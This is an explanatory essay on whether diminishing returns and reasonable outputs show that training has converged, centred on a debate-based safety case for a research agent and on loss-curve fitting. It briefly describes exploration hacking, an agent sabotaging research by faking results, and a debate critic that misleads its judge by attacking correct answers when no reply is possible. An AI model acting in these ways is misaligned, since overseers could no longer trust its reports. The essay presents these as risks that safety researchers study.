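# Diminishing returns and reasonable outputs as evidence that training has converged

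## What it means for training to have converged, and why safety arguments rely on it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, in many small steps until it does its task well. Practitioners say that training has converged when more of it would no longer improve the model. For most purposes it hardly matters whether this is exactly true, since a translation model that could have been slightly better is still useful. But some arguments that an AI system is safe depend on it much more heavily. They combine a proof that a system at the optimum of its training objective would be honest with the premise that training reached that optimum. The usual evidence for that premise is that extra training now brings little gain and that a sample of outputs looks roughly sensible.

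### Loss, gradient and level ground

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its training task. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes each training step as having two passes. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the software compares them with the correct answers to calculate the loss. In the backward pass, the software calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall as each weight increased. Together these slopes form the gradient. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that should lower the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. Because a batch is only a small random sample of the data, the gradient is a noisy estimate, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Engineers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals.

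Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to compare the model's outputs with. The model acts, each attempt receives a reward, and training changes the weights to raise the average reward. Everything below about regions of low loss also applies to regions of high average reward in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model has just two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y⁴/4 − y²/2. We can picture the loss as the height of the ground on a map, with x increasing to the east and y to the north. The ground is level at three points, which are the centre and the points one unit north and south of it. These are stationary points, meaning that the gradient there is zero. The northern and southern points are local optima because every small step from them leads up. The centre is a saddle point because the ground rises to the east and west but falls to the north and south.

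If gradient descent starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001, almost due east of the pass, with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss drops from 1 to nearly 0 in the first twenty steps. Over the next thirty it changes by less than 0.01, and anyone who stopped there would see a flat loss curve with the model still close to the pass. Meanwhile, the northward offset grows by about 10% per step. By around step 90, the model has moved into the northern hollow and the loss has fallen by another 0.25.

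Adding a slight tilt to the ground (an extra term of 0.1y) makes the southern hollow deeper than the northern one. A model in the northern hollow is still at a local optimum, and inspecting its immediate surroundings would not reveal that a deeper hollow exists. Real networks have billions of weights, so nobody can draw the whole map. Engineers have only the record of the loss and whatever local measurements are practical.

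### Four things "converged" can mean

Google's glossary defines convergence both as a state in which "loss values change very little or not at all with each iteration" and as a state in which additional training won't improve the model. The first definition describes the loss curve's recent past, while the second makes a prediction. At step 50 in the two-weight example, the loss roughly met the first definition, but more training would still have improved the model. The glossary warns that in deep learning the loss can stay almost constant for many iterations before it descends, which produces a "false sense of convergence". The claim that the loss has stopped falling is therefore the easiest convergence claim to check, but also the weakest.

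Convergence can also mean that the weights have stopped moving, which usually hasn't happened when performance levels off. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) tested this directly on convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. The researchers resumed training networks whose performance had already converged, and tracked how far the weights moved at each step and how far they were in total from where they had started. Across a variety of architectures, neither distance settled to zero. The weights kept moving, in a pattern the paper treats as a kind of diffusion, while performance stayed the same. Weights that had stopped moving wouldn't prove much either, because setting the learning rate to zero stops them at any point in training.

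Theorems about optima require convergence in the sense that the weights have reached a local optimum, where the gradient is zero and no small step in any direction lowers the loss. The weights can move in billions of directions, and a single one that lowers the loss is enough to show that they aren't at a local optimum. A flat loss curve can't establish this kind of convergence, because the curve can also flatten near a saddle point or on a long, gentle slope that training has barely begun to descend.

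The remaining possibility is that the behaviour has settled, so that the model answers and acts much as it will after further training. Different behaviours can change in different ways during training, as in the experiment described in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The researchers trained one language model to propose solutions to competition mathematics problems and another to criticise them, with a weaker model as judge. The accuracy of the proposals kept rising throughout. After about the first fifty steps, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, because the critic had learned to attack every proposal in harsh and emotive terms, including correct ones. In the longer version of the game, the critic would first agree with the proposal and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer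 reply. These results come from a single random seed, but they are enough to show that a smooth curve for the quantity the researchers cared about most can hide a change in another behaviour. Evidence that behaviour has settled therefore applies only to the behaviours that were measured.

### The debate safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. AI researchers recently borrowed the idea from industries where failures kill people. Early AI safety cases argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or that outside safeguards would stop it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025) sketches a case for a slightly superhuman research agent that is too capable for the first argument to apply. The agent works for an AI company in an offline datacentre, and the concern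 is that it could sabotage research, for example by faking results. The details are hypothetical because the sketch is meant to identify what evidence is missing.

Human supervisors cannot reliably grade such a system's work, so in the sketch the system is trained by debate. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and the decision of a judge (a model that simulates human judgement) determines both models' rewards. The hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win. In the version used, prover-estimator debate, one model breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns probabilities to them.

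The resulting argument combines theory showing that the system is safe at equilibrium with some empirical data showing that training appears to have reached it. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk given shortly before the sketch appeared, placed this approach between pure testing, which can never cover every case in advance, and a full proof of what a model will do on every input, which seems out of reach.

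When two models train against each other, a change to one alters the landscape the other is optimizing over, so the sketch needs the idea of an equilibrium. A policy is the whole rule by which a model chooses its outputs. A pair of policies is a local equilibrium if neither model can do better by making a small change to its own policy. It is an approximate global equilibrium if neither model can gain more than a small amount by changing its own policy, however large the change. Buhl and colleagues point out that these are equilibria over policies or model weights, not over the moves in a single debate.

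Their first key claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. They break it into three steps:

1. An efficient pair of models exists that would be in such an equilibrium.
2. Training has converged to a local equilibrium.
3. That local equilibrium is an approximate global one.

Whether the pair exists is a mathematical question, and a proof would have to show that the estimator needs only a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover. The authors worry most about the move from local to global, especially about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. To address this, they ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards, but they say they don't yet know how to get them.

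Buhl and colleagues support the middle step with one sentence, labelled E4.2 in their diagram. They write that developers can observe that the returns from training are diminishing and check that the outputs look "at least roughly reasonable". They do not say how far the returns must diminish, over how long a stretch of training, or how many outputs someone should read.

This step is easy to confuse with another gap that they do discuss. Under the move from local to global, they list the possibility that SGD lands in a local minimum and never reaches the equilibrium they want, and they concede that they have no good evidence against it. E4.2 addresses only the middle step, which is whether the models have reached any minimum at all. Even perfect evidence for that step would not show which minimum they had reached, so it would leave the other possibility open.

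### Why the error bound needs convergence

The second key claim in the sketch is that the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, and it is a claim about approximate global equilibria only. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, supply the theorem behind it, and its proof shows where convergence comes in. (Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from the way they had defined stability.)

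The debate breaks down a question through d levels. The stability parameter ρ limits how far errors spread upwards: if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion drawn from them is wrong with probability at most ρp. The parameter α is the most a player could still gain by changing its policy. More exactly, the estimator must be within α of its best reply to the prover, and the prover within α of the best it could do given such replies. If the prover can nearly always answer the subquestions, stability nearly always holds, and α is below ε/ρ^(d+1) for some small ε, then the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

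The proof compares two payoffs. Let γ be the fraction of questions that the prover gets wrong.

- Some affordable estimator could hold this prover's average payoff down to (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1), plus a small allowance. The actual estimator is within α of the best reply, so the prover earns at most α more than that.
- An honest prover would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), even against the best reply to it. The actual prover cannot gain more than α by switching, so its present payoff is at most α below this figure.

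Combining the two gives γ ≤ 3ε + 2αρ^(d+1). This bound assumes that both players have converged, and the factor ρ^(d+1) magnifies any shortfall in convergence.

With ε = 0.01, ρ = 2 and five levels of debate, for example, ρ^(d+1) is 64. The theorem then guarantees an error rate under 5%, but only if α is below about 0.00016. If a player could still gain 0.01, the same inequality caps the error rate at 131%, which rules nothing out. The final round alone can move a player's payoff by up to a full point in either direction, so a gain of 0.01 could easily be lost in the noise of a training curve.

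Debaters who stopped short of equilibrium might still be honest, and a missed improvement might be too small to matter. But the argument would no longer give a reason to think they were honest, and the same problem would affect the rest of the sketch. The third key claim is that continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting. The fourth is that the agent cannot take enough bad actions to do serious damage, which developers would calculate from that error rate.

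Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a more direct check. If the debaters can't support their arguments properly, the prover's expected payoff falls below a known threshold, so one can "read off" from the payoff whether training has succeeded. This improves on checking whether a curve has flattened, because it compares the curve with a number fixed in advance. But the check still requires convergence. The theorem guarantees that some estimator could push a dishonest prover's payoff down, but a poorly trained estimator may fail to do so, which makes a high payoff as much a sign of a weak estimator as of an honest prover.

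Buhl and colleagues judge the argument as a whole "not strong with current techniques", and they list whether training reliably reaches equilibrium as a question for experiments. They propose, among other tests, freezing one debater while the other continues to train against it, and examining how performance responds to small perturbations of the weights.

Their employer at the time, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has since put the question to outside researchers. *Learning Theory*, a page in AISI's call for alignment research, says that guarantees stated as equilibria "only hold if training sufficiently converges", and asks whether learning theory can be used to detect that models are at a local minimum. AISI wrote in its alignment team's May 2025 research agenda that existing theory can be used to predict when training will come close to the optimum, but only if everything is convex,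 which roughly means that the landscape is a single bowl. Even the two-weight example does not meet that condition.

The expected signal may also never arrive. A commenter on the forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* predicted that debaters will always keep improving with further reinforcement learning, at least as measured by Elo, a rating based on wins and losses against other players. Developers would then never find out whether the debaters were good enough. That seems right as far as it goes, since returns can diminish for a very long time without ending, and E4.2 refers only to "diminishing" returns.

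*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases as justifications put together after development, whereas the established practice in safety-critical industries is to use a safety case throughout a system's life. The same criticism applies to claims that training has converged. Following the established practice would presumably mean choosing the test and the pass mark before the training run. A developer who waits until the run is finished has a good deal of freedom in deciding whether the curve looks flat.

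### How to measure the strength of the evidence

E4.2 names two observations but doesn't state how much either should change our confidence that training has converged. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making safety cases more rigorous, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation, not merely fit the claim. The natural measure of this is the probability of the observation if training has converged, divided by its probability if training has not.

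P(observation | converged) / P(observation | not converged)

This is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the "weight of evidence" that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in their wartime codebreaking. If the ratio is 1, the observation isn't evidence for or against the claim, however well it fits the claim. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by the ratio gives the updated odds.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, a program that decides whether another program has passed its tests. The evidence that the oracle is sound is its good record on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that record doesn't show that the oracle is sound for the new ones, and without further information the evidence has no weight. Reasonable-looking outputs are open to the same doubt as evidence that training has converged, because the sketch starts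 from a pretrained language model, which can produce reasonable-looking text before the first debate.

Checking whether a training curve is flat can be a poor way to confirm convergence and still be a good way to rule it out. Suppose, for illustration, that a converged run shows a flat curve with probability 0.95. If an unconverged run shows one with probability 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 19, and someone who started at even odds should become 95% confident that the run has converged. If an unconverged run shows one with probability 0.5, the ratio is only 1.9, and their confidence should rise to only about 66%. In that second case, a curve that is still falling steeply has a ratio of 0.1, which should lower their confidence from 50% to about 9%.

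Real probabilities of this kind are mostly guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using "low", "medium" and "high" in most cases. Even so, the ratio guards against a common mistake. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that confidence in a claim can be high after the evidence is in merely because it was high before, in which case the evidence contributed little. It also relates the value of a second piece of evidence to how surprising or diverse it is relative to the first, so two signals that a stalled run would produce together shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

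Most of the difficulty is in the denominator of the ratio, because "not converged" covers very different situations. A run stopped while its loss is still falling steeply will rarely show a flat curve, while a run stalled near a saddle point will nearly always show one. Suppose these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. If nine in ten unconverged runs were stopped early and the rest stalled, a flat curve gives a ratio of almost 7. If half of them stalled, the ratio is 1.9. A flat curve can therefore be fairly good or quite weak evidence of convergence, depending on how often training stalls at points that are not optima.

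## What a flattening loss curve shows

A loss curve can flatten before a run has converged even when the run isn't stalled near a saddle point. The run can be moving steadily towards an optimum, but so slowly that each stretch of training barely lowers the loss. To distinguish such a run from one that has nearly converged, a developer needs to know how far the loss still has to fall, which can't be determined from the slope alone.

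### The same slope with different distances to go

Two simple formulas for a falling loss show why. The first is a power law:

L(t) = L_inf + A t^(−a)

Here t is the number of training steps, A and a are positive constants, and L_inf is the asymptote, the value the curve approaches as training continues without end. The remaining gap is A t^(−a), and the loss falls by aA t^(−a−1) per step. Dividing one by the other gives:

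gap = t × slope / a

The second formula is exponential decay, L(t) = L_inf + B e^(−t/τ), where the time constant τ is the number of steps in which the gap shrinks to about 37% of its size. Here gap = τ × slope, and τ is constant throughout training. The power law's multiplier, t/a, grows with every step, so under the power law the gap can be large even when the slope is small late in a long run.

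Suppose a model's loss after t training steps is L(t) = 2 + 10 t^(−0.3). At 100,000 steps, the loss is 2.316, still 0.316 above its asymptote of 2, although the last 10,000 steps lowered it by only about 0.01, which makes useful training look finished. Halving that gap would require training to about 1 million steps. If the loss were instead decaying exponentially, with the same slope at 100,000 steps and a time constant of 10,000 steps, it would have only 0.0095 left to fall.

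That exponential would be easy to recognise because its loss would have been falling much faster a little earlier. An exponential with τ of about 77,000 is harder to rule out because it matches both the slope and the curvature of the power law at step 100,000.

| Curve | Drop, steps 80,000–90,000 | Drop, steps 90,000–100,000 | Still to fall | Further steps to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
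| Power law, a = 0.3 | 0.0117 | 0.0102 | 0.316 | 908,000 |
| Exponential, τ = 10,000 | 0.0443 | 0.0163 | 0.0095 | 7,000 |
| Exponential, τ = 77,000 | 0.0115 | 0.0101 | 0.073 | 53,000 |

The first and last curves have almost the same recent history, yet the power law's loss has more than four times as far to fall. In general, an exponential matched in this way has a remaining gap a/(1 + a) times the power law's, so the error from assuming an exponential is worst when a is small, which is also when training is slowest. The two curves differ more earlier in the run. If both have a loss of 2.316 at step 100,000, the power law's loss was 2.63 at step 10,000 and the exponential's was 2.48.

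Under either formula, returns diminish from the first step, so developers could stop a run at almost any point and still observe the diminishing returns that the debate safety case sketch calls for.

### How a power law comes to look finished

Loss charts usually have linear axes. On such a chart, 10 centimetres tall with the loss running from 2 to 12, the example curve drops more than 9 centimetres in the first tenth of the run and about 3 millimetres in the rest. The last 10,000 steps account for a tenth of a millimetre. Continuing the run and redrawing the chart would give much the same picture, because a power law has the same shape at every scale once the vertical axis is adjusted to fit. The "elbow" where progress seems to end depends on where the chart stops, so it moves to the right as the run gets longer.

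Short windows make this worse, because the measured loss varies from batch to batch. Suppose single-batch losses in the example scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 1,000 steps, the expected drop in average loss from the first hundred steps to the last hundred is 0.0009, with a standard error of 0.007. That drop is too small to detect, so the run looks flat. Over 10,000 steps, the expected drop from the first thousand to the last thousand is 0.009, with a standard error of 0.002, so the same run is clearly still improving.

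Researchers usually smooth noisy loss curves, and often need to. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, average the loss over 100 steps. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a running average over a similar number of steps, and excludes the first 2,000 of 42,000 steps from its fits. But a reader who sees only the smoothed curve can't tell how noisy the loss was, and so can't judge how large a trend the noise might be hiding.

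In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) infer convergence from flattening loss curves. They trained three guard models, which judge whether an AI agent operating a computer is behaving safely, for about 4,200 to 10,000 steps. They report "stable convergence" for all three, citing smoothed curves that "consistently decrease and flatten over time". The final losses are better evidence here than the flattening. They were 0.0070, 0.0030 and 0.0015, and the usual loss for this kind of model can't go below zero, so the loss on the training data could fall very little further. Most language-model training has no known floor so close to the final loss.

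Feng and colleagues themselves say that their curves are meant to show "optimization behavior rather than final safety capability". Their other results support this. The model whose loss finished at 0.0015 was right on only 57.8% of cases in R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records in a format it hadn't trained on.

Logarithmic axes partly solve the visual problem. With the step count on a logarithmic axis, the example loss falls by 0.63 between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and by 0.31 between 10,000 and 100,000, so it should fall by about 0.16 over the next tenfold increase. Subtracting an estimate of the asymptote from the loss and taking logarithms on both axes tests for a power law, which becomes a straight line with slope −a if the estimate is right. An exponential becomes straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Skipping the subtraction is a common mistake, and it makes a power law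 bend and level off even on log axes.

Whether a real training curve appears to flatten can depend on the choice of axis. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B as it trains further on long documents. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, falls in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of N, the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The researchers fit the formula A log(N) + B, yet they describe the gains as gradually saturating. The formula has no asymptote, and under it every doubling of the data brings the same improvement. It must fail eventually, because perplexity can't fall below 1, but the fit doesn't show where.

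"Plateau" is just as ambiguous. In *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025), the loss in a run on 400 million tokens "plateaus around 2.12", while a run with the same settings on a billion tokens reaches about 2.03. Both started near 2.35, so the loss fell by over a third more in the second run. But the longer run had a lower loss almost from the start, so its length can't fully explain the difference.

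### Fitting the asymptote

Fitting the power law L(t) = L_inf + A·t^(−a) to the curve gives an estimate of L_inf, the loss that the curve approaches as t grows. For any fixed exponent a, the law is a straight line in t^(−a), so ordinary least squares gives the best L_inf and A, and only a requires a search. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to fit a law with computing power in place of t.

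The fit is easy to compute but hard to trust until the curve is close to its asymptote, because before then a lower asymptote and a smaller exponent can compensate for each other. Suppose we fit only the second half of the example run, from step 50,000 to step 100,000. A power law with an asymptote of 2.2 and an exponent of 0.70 stays within 0.003 of the true curve throughout, and so does one with an asymptote of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.12. At the end of the run, the loss still has 0.12 to fall under the first fit and 0.82 under the second.

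Differences of 0.003 in loss are within the ordinary variation between training runs. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) repeats some of its small-model runs with different random seeds, and in one case estimates an error of 0.004 on a loss of about 3.06. It also compares two formulas for a model grown from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters (weights). Their errors are similar overall, but at the far end of the data, one formula has half the squared error of the other and bends upwards. The far end is the part that matters for estimating an asymptote, but it has the fewest points.

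Fitting the curve to the whole run helps because it covers a wider range of t. But the first steps often follow a different pattern, so researchers leave some out, and how many they leave out can change the result.

Limits placed on the fit can also decide the result in advance. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) fits a saturating exponential to the progress of medical language models and uses it to calculate how many tokens a model needs to achieve 90% of its total gain. It allows the fitted asymptote to lie above the best observed score by at most half the range of the scores. This is a sensible way to keep the asymptote from growing without bound when the aim is to compare speeds. A convergence test that used the same limit would be circular, because the limit rules out any fit in which most of the gain is still to come. A similar limit on the second half of the worked example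 would allow a remaining fall of at most 0.037, when the true figure is 0.316.

A bootstrap is the usual way to estimate a confidence interval for the asymptote. It adds the residuals (the differences between the data and the fitted curve) back to the fitted curve at random to make an artificial data set, then fits a new curve to that data. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted asymptotes form the interval. Neighbouring points on a loss curve tend to err in the same direction, so moving the residuals in blocks is safer than shuffling them one by one, which makes the interval too narrow.

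*Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) fits a power law to the loss of models that generate jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments, as the amount of training data grows. The 95% interval for the asymptote is narrow, from 7.170 to 7.195, although the interval for A spans a factor of 26. Even this good result needs care. The paper notes that a single data point dominates the fit, and the three largest data sets had only one run each. The interval for the asymptote is also more than a hundred times as wide as the remaining gain of about 0.00016 that the theorem allowed in the worked debate example, although loss and debate payoffs are on different scales.

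A bootstrap also assumes that the chosen formula is correct. The curves with asymptotes of 1.5 and 2.2 are both power laws, and an exponential could give a different value. A developer should therefore fit several families of curves with the last part of the run held out, see which ones predict it, and report the full range of their asymptotes. If that range includes a value far below the current loss, the curve hasn't shown convergence, even if it looks flat.

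### The shape of real loss curves

There is good reason to expect the loss to follow something like a power law. If a model learns many separate things, each at its own exponential rate, and the rates vary widely enough, the total loss can look like a power law for a long time. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds a related pattern in real training. The loss on an individual token in its context tends to drop over a short stretch of training, at widely different times for different tokens. These drops add up to the smooth decline in total loss.

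*From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) notes that an apparent power law may stop once a finite range of slow components has run out. A straight line on log axes therefore doesn't prove that large gains remain, and people reading a loss curve can overestimate the remaining gains as well as underestimate them.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) closely studied the shape of loss curves in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers, the design behind most language models, with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the next pixel in small images or the next move in chess games. The data included no ordinary text. They also trained simpler networks on an artificial regression task. They trained each model for its compute-optimal length, which makes the best use of a given amount of computing for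 a model of that size.

To compare the loss curves of models of different sizes, Qiu and colleagues measured progress as a fraction of the full run, subtracted an estimate of the irreducible loss (the part that no model could remove), and divided the result by its final value. The curves then nearly coincided, which the researchers call scaling collapse. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves for different sizes differed by less than the random variation between runs of a single size, in some cases for the whole second half of training.

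With a constant learning rate, and without the first billion tokens, the image models' curves fit a sum of power laws:

L(t, p) = L0 + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

Here t is the number of training tokens, p is the number of parameters, L0 is the irreducible loss, and constant multipliers are omitted. More training shrinks t^(−μ), but only a larger model shrinks p^(−ν). Training compute is proportional to t × p, and for a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest where μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν). If the exponents are equal, so are the two terms, and further training could remove up to half of the reducible loss that remains at the compute-optimal stopping point.

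So a run can be the right length on economic grounds and still be far from convergence. Collapse isn't evidence of convergence, since every normalised curve ends at 1 by construction, wherever the developer stopped. But it can reveal a run that has gone wrong. Bergsma and colleagues found collapse in language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters trained on ordinary text, and then built the Celerity family of models around it. In the 1.8-billion-parameter run, a numerical fault made the curve depart from the family's curve well before the raw loss started to rise.

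Bergsma and colleagues also found that when a model trains on more tokens per parameter, its loss curve drops earlier and stays flat for longer, as a fraction of the run. A long flat stretch is therefore normal in a long run. The developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language models, reported that their loss curves "did not show any sign of saturation". Bergsma and colleagues quote this and comment that it is unclear how anyone would recognise saturation.

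The sum of power laws breaks down under most schedules that lower the learning rate, including those used in most real training. Newer formulas add terms for the schedule. The multi-power law described in *Puro-2B* (2026) combines one power law for overall progress with a separate response to each cut in the learning rate. Bu and colleagues, at Meta, derive a formula for the normalised curve that includes the learning-rate schedule and leaves out an initial stretch of training, whose length they fit to the data. Using runs of models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, they forecast the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%, with an average error of 0.16%.

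That forecast is very accurate, but it only predicts the loss at the end of a planned run. A developer who wants to know whether training has converged needs to know what would happen if the run continued. The forecast is also not quite precise enough, because half a percent of a loss of 2.3 is about 0.012, which is more than the loss fell in the last 10,000 steps of the worked example.

The amount to subtract from the curves before comparing them is also unsettled. Qiu and colleagues got the curves to line up best by subtracting the estimated irreducible loss, and Bergsma and colleagues by subtracting nothing. Bu and colleagues fit the amount separately and report that their forecasts get worse with the earlier choices. If curves can line up under such different subtractions, their alignment is weak evidence of where they are heading.

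### Training past the compute-optimal point

For language models, the compute-optimal amount of data is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the optimum shifts further towards small models and long training if the developer also counts the compute used to generate many answers to each question.

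An extreme case is Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M*, a 350-million-parameter model released in March 2026. The company extended its pretraining from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 tokens per parameter, which is 4,000 times the usual rule of 20. In the talk *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models*, Labonne (2026), the company's head of pretraining, reports that performance kept improving as the number of tokens grew, and that even 28 trillion is below the optimum according to the newer scaling laws.

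This claim is about performance, and neither the talk nor the release post gives a loss curve. The published benchmarks don't isolate the effect of the extra data either, because the new version was also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 18.2 to 40.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, but only from 19.3 to 20.0 on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge.

The evidence about the loss itself comes from less extreme runs. The smallest Llama 2 model was trained on nearly 300 tokens per parameter, and its developers' remark about saturation also applies to it. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the exponents of its power laws stay constant for models trained far beyond the compute-optimal ratio, both for transformers in earlier work and for xLSTM, an alternative design. None of this suggests that the loss naturally stops falling near the amount of data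 that developers usually choose.

Progress figures from a single long run can easily give the impression that little improvement remains. *ZGCM-1* (2026) evaluates 54 checkpoints over 4.19 trillion tokens of pretraining. By 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92% of its total improvement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the last 1.7 trillion added another 2.58 points. But that total includes only the improvement made before training stopped. By the same measure, the worked example had made 99% of its improvement by step 60,000, when its loss still had 0.37 to fall.

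Training until the loss actually stops falling may not be desirable anyway. *Overtrained language models are harder to finetune* compares two versions of OLMo-1B, an openly released model, after further training to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to later changes as pretraining continues.

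## How the learning rate can flatten the curve

Most developers change the learning rate during a run, so some steps move the weights much further than others. The formulas for power laws and exponentials don't account for this because they count every step equally. A high learning rate can keep the loss high while the model is still improving, and a very low one can flatten the loss only because the weights have almost stopped moving. A flat loss curve is therefore hard to interpret without a plot of the learning rate over the same steps.

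### The noise floor

Consider a model with one weight, x, and loss ½λx². The optimum is at x = 0, and the curvature λ measures how steep the sides of the bowl are. The true gradient is λx, but each batch gives a noisy estimate, λx + ξ, where ξ has mean zero and variance s². With learning rate η, one step gives:

x_new = (1 − ηλ)x − ηξ

The first term pulls x towards the optimum, and the second knocks it off course. Because the noise is independent of x, the average of x², written V, changes as follows:

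V_new = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²s²

V stops changing when the noise adds as much as the pull removes, at V = ηs²/(λ(2 − ηλ)). Multiplying by λ/2 gives the average loss at that point:

noise floor = ηs² / (2(2 − ηλ))

When ηλ is small, the floor is about ηs²/4, so training at a fixed learning rate never settles at the optimum. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as fast convergence to a ball around the optimum. A smaller learning rate gives a smaller ball, but the weights take longer to reach it. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) extends the formula to a bowl-shaped loss with many weights and shows that doubling the batch size halves the floor.

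A bowl-shaped loss function is a crude model of a neural network's, but researchers still find it useful. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) uses it as one starting point for its forecasts.

With η = 0.1, λ = 1 and s² = 1, the noise floor is 0.026. For runs that start at x = 1, where the loss is 0.5, the average loss comes within 10% of the floor after about 25 steps. After that, the average loss is nearly flat, but x is typically about 0.23 away from the optimum, and the loss at any one step fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Measuring the loss on more data wouldn't remove these fluctuations, because the weights are still moving.

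### Progress along a valley

Now add a second weight, y, and let the loss fall gently as y grows:

loss = ½x² − 0.001y

The landscape is now a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes slightly downhill. Suppose the noise affects only x. With η = 0.1, each step moves y by 0.0001 and lowers the loss by one ten-millionth. Ten thousand steps lower it by 0.001, while the loss fluctuates by about 0.04. Comparing the average loss over the first thousand steps with the average over the last thousand wouldn't reveal the decrease either, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.005.

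If an engineer now cuts the learning rate to 0.01, the noise floor drops from 0.026 to 0.0025, and the loss reaches it within about 250 steps. This lowers the loss by 24 times as much as the previous ten thousand steps did. Nearly all of the drop comes from x fluctuating less, rather than from hidden progress becoming visible, and it would be about as large if the valley floor were level.

The engineer could see the progress itself only by cutting the learning rate at two points in the run, ten thousand steps apart, and comparing the resulting losses, which would differ by 0.001. The loss fluctuates by about 0.004 even at a learning rate of 0.01, so the rate would have to fall to roughly 0.001 before the difference began to stand out in single readings.

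Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjectured that the loss landscape of language-model pretraining resembles a vast version of this valley, with a river winding along the bottom. They proved that, for a straight river, the model's speed downstream is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Noise across the valley adds a term to the loss that is also proportional to the learning rate. (Their theorem gives this term as ησ²/2 for each steep direction, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the noise variance. The exact value for a simple bowl is half that, which is still proportional to the learning rate.) A high learning rate therefore raises the measured loss while the model makes faster progress.

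In a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls quickly. The loss declines slowly during the constant phase and drops sharply once the decay begins. According to *ScheduleFree+* (2026), the decay typically takes up 10% of the run. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* that the developers of the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 used WSD.

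Wen and colleagues trained language models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters, using a variant of WSD that decays the learning rate several times in one run. The rate fell to a tenth of its peak at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, and went straight back up after the first two decays. For comparison, they trained a separate model to each length with a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run. At each length, the validation losses (losses on data kept out of training) of the two approaches differed by at most 0.006. A model that had matched a finished run at 50 billion tokens could therefore go on to match much longer finished runs, so reaching the end of a decay did not show that it had no more to learn.

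Wen and colleagues also measured the loss landscape directly. They took a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that had been trained on 20 billion tokens and trained it on 5 billion more, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. They then calculated the loss at points along the straight line between the starting and final weights. The loss fell smoothly along the whole line for the decaying rate, but for the constant rate it dipped in the middle, as it would if the two checkpoints lay on opposite sides of a valley. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) found the same two shapes in a 160-million-parameter language model and in an image classifier with only 334,000 parameters.

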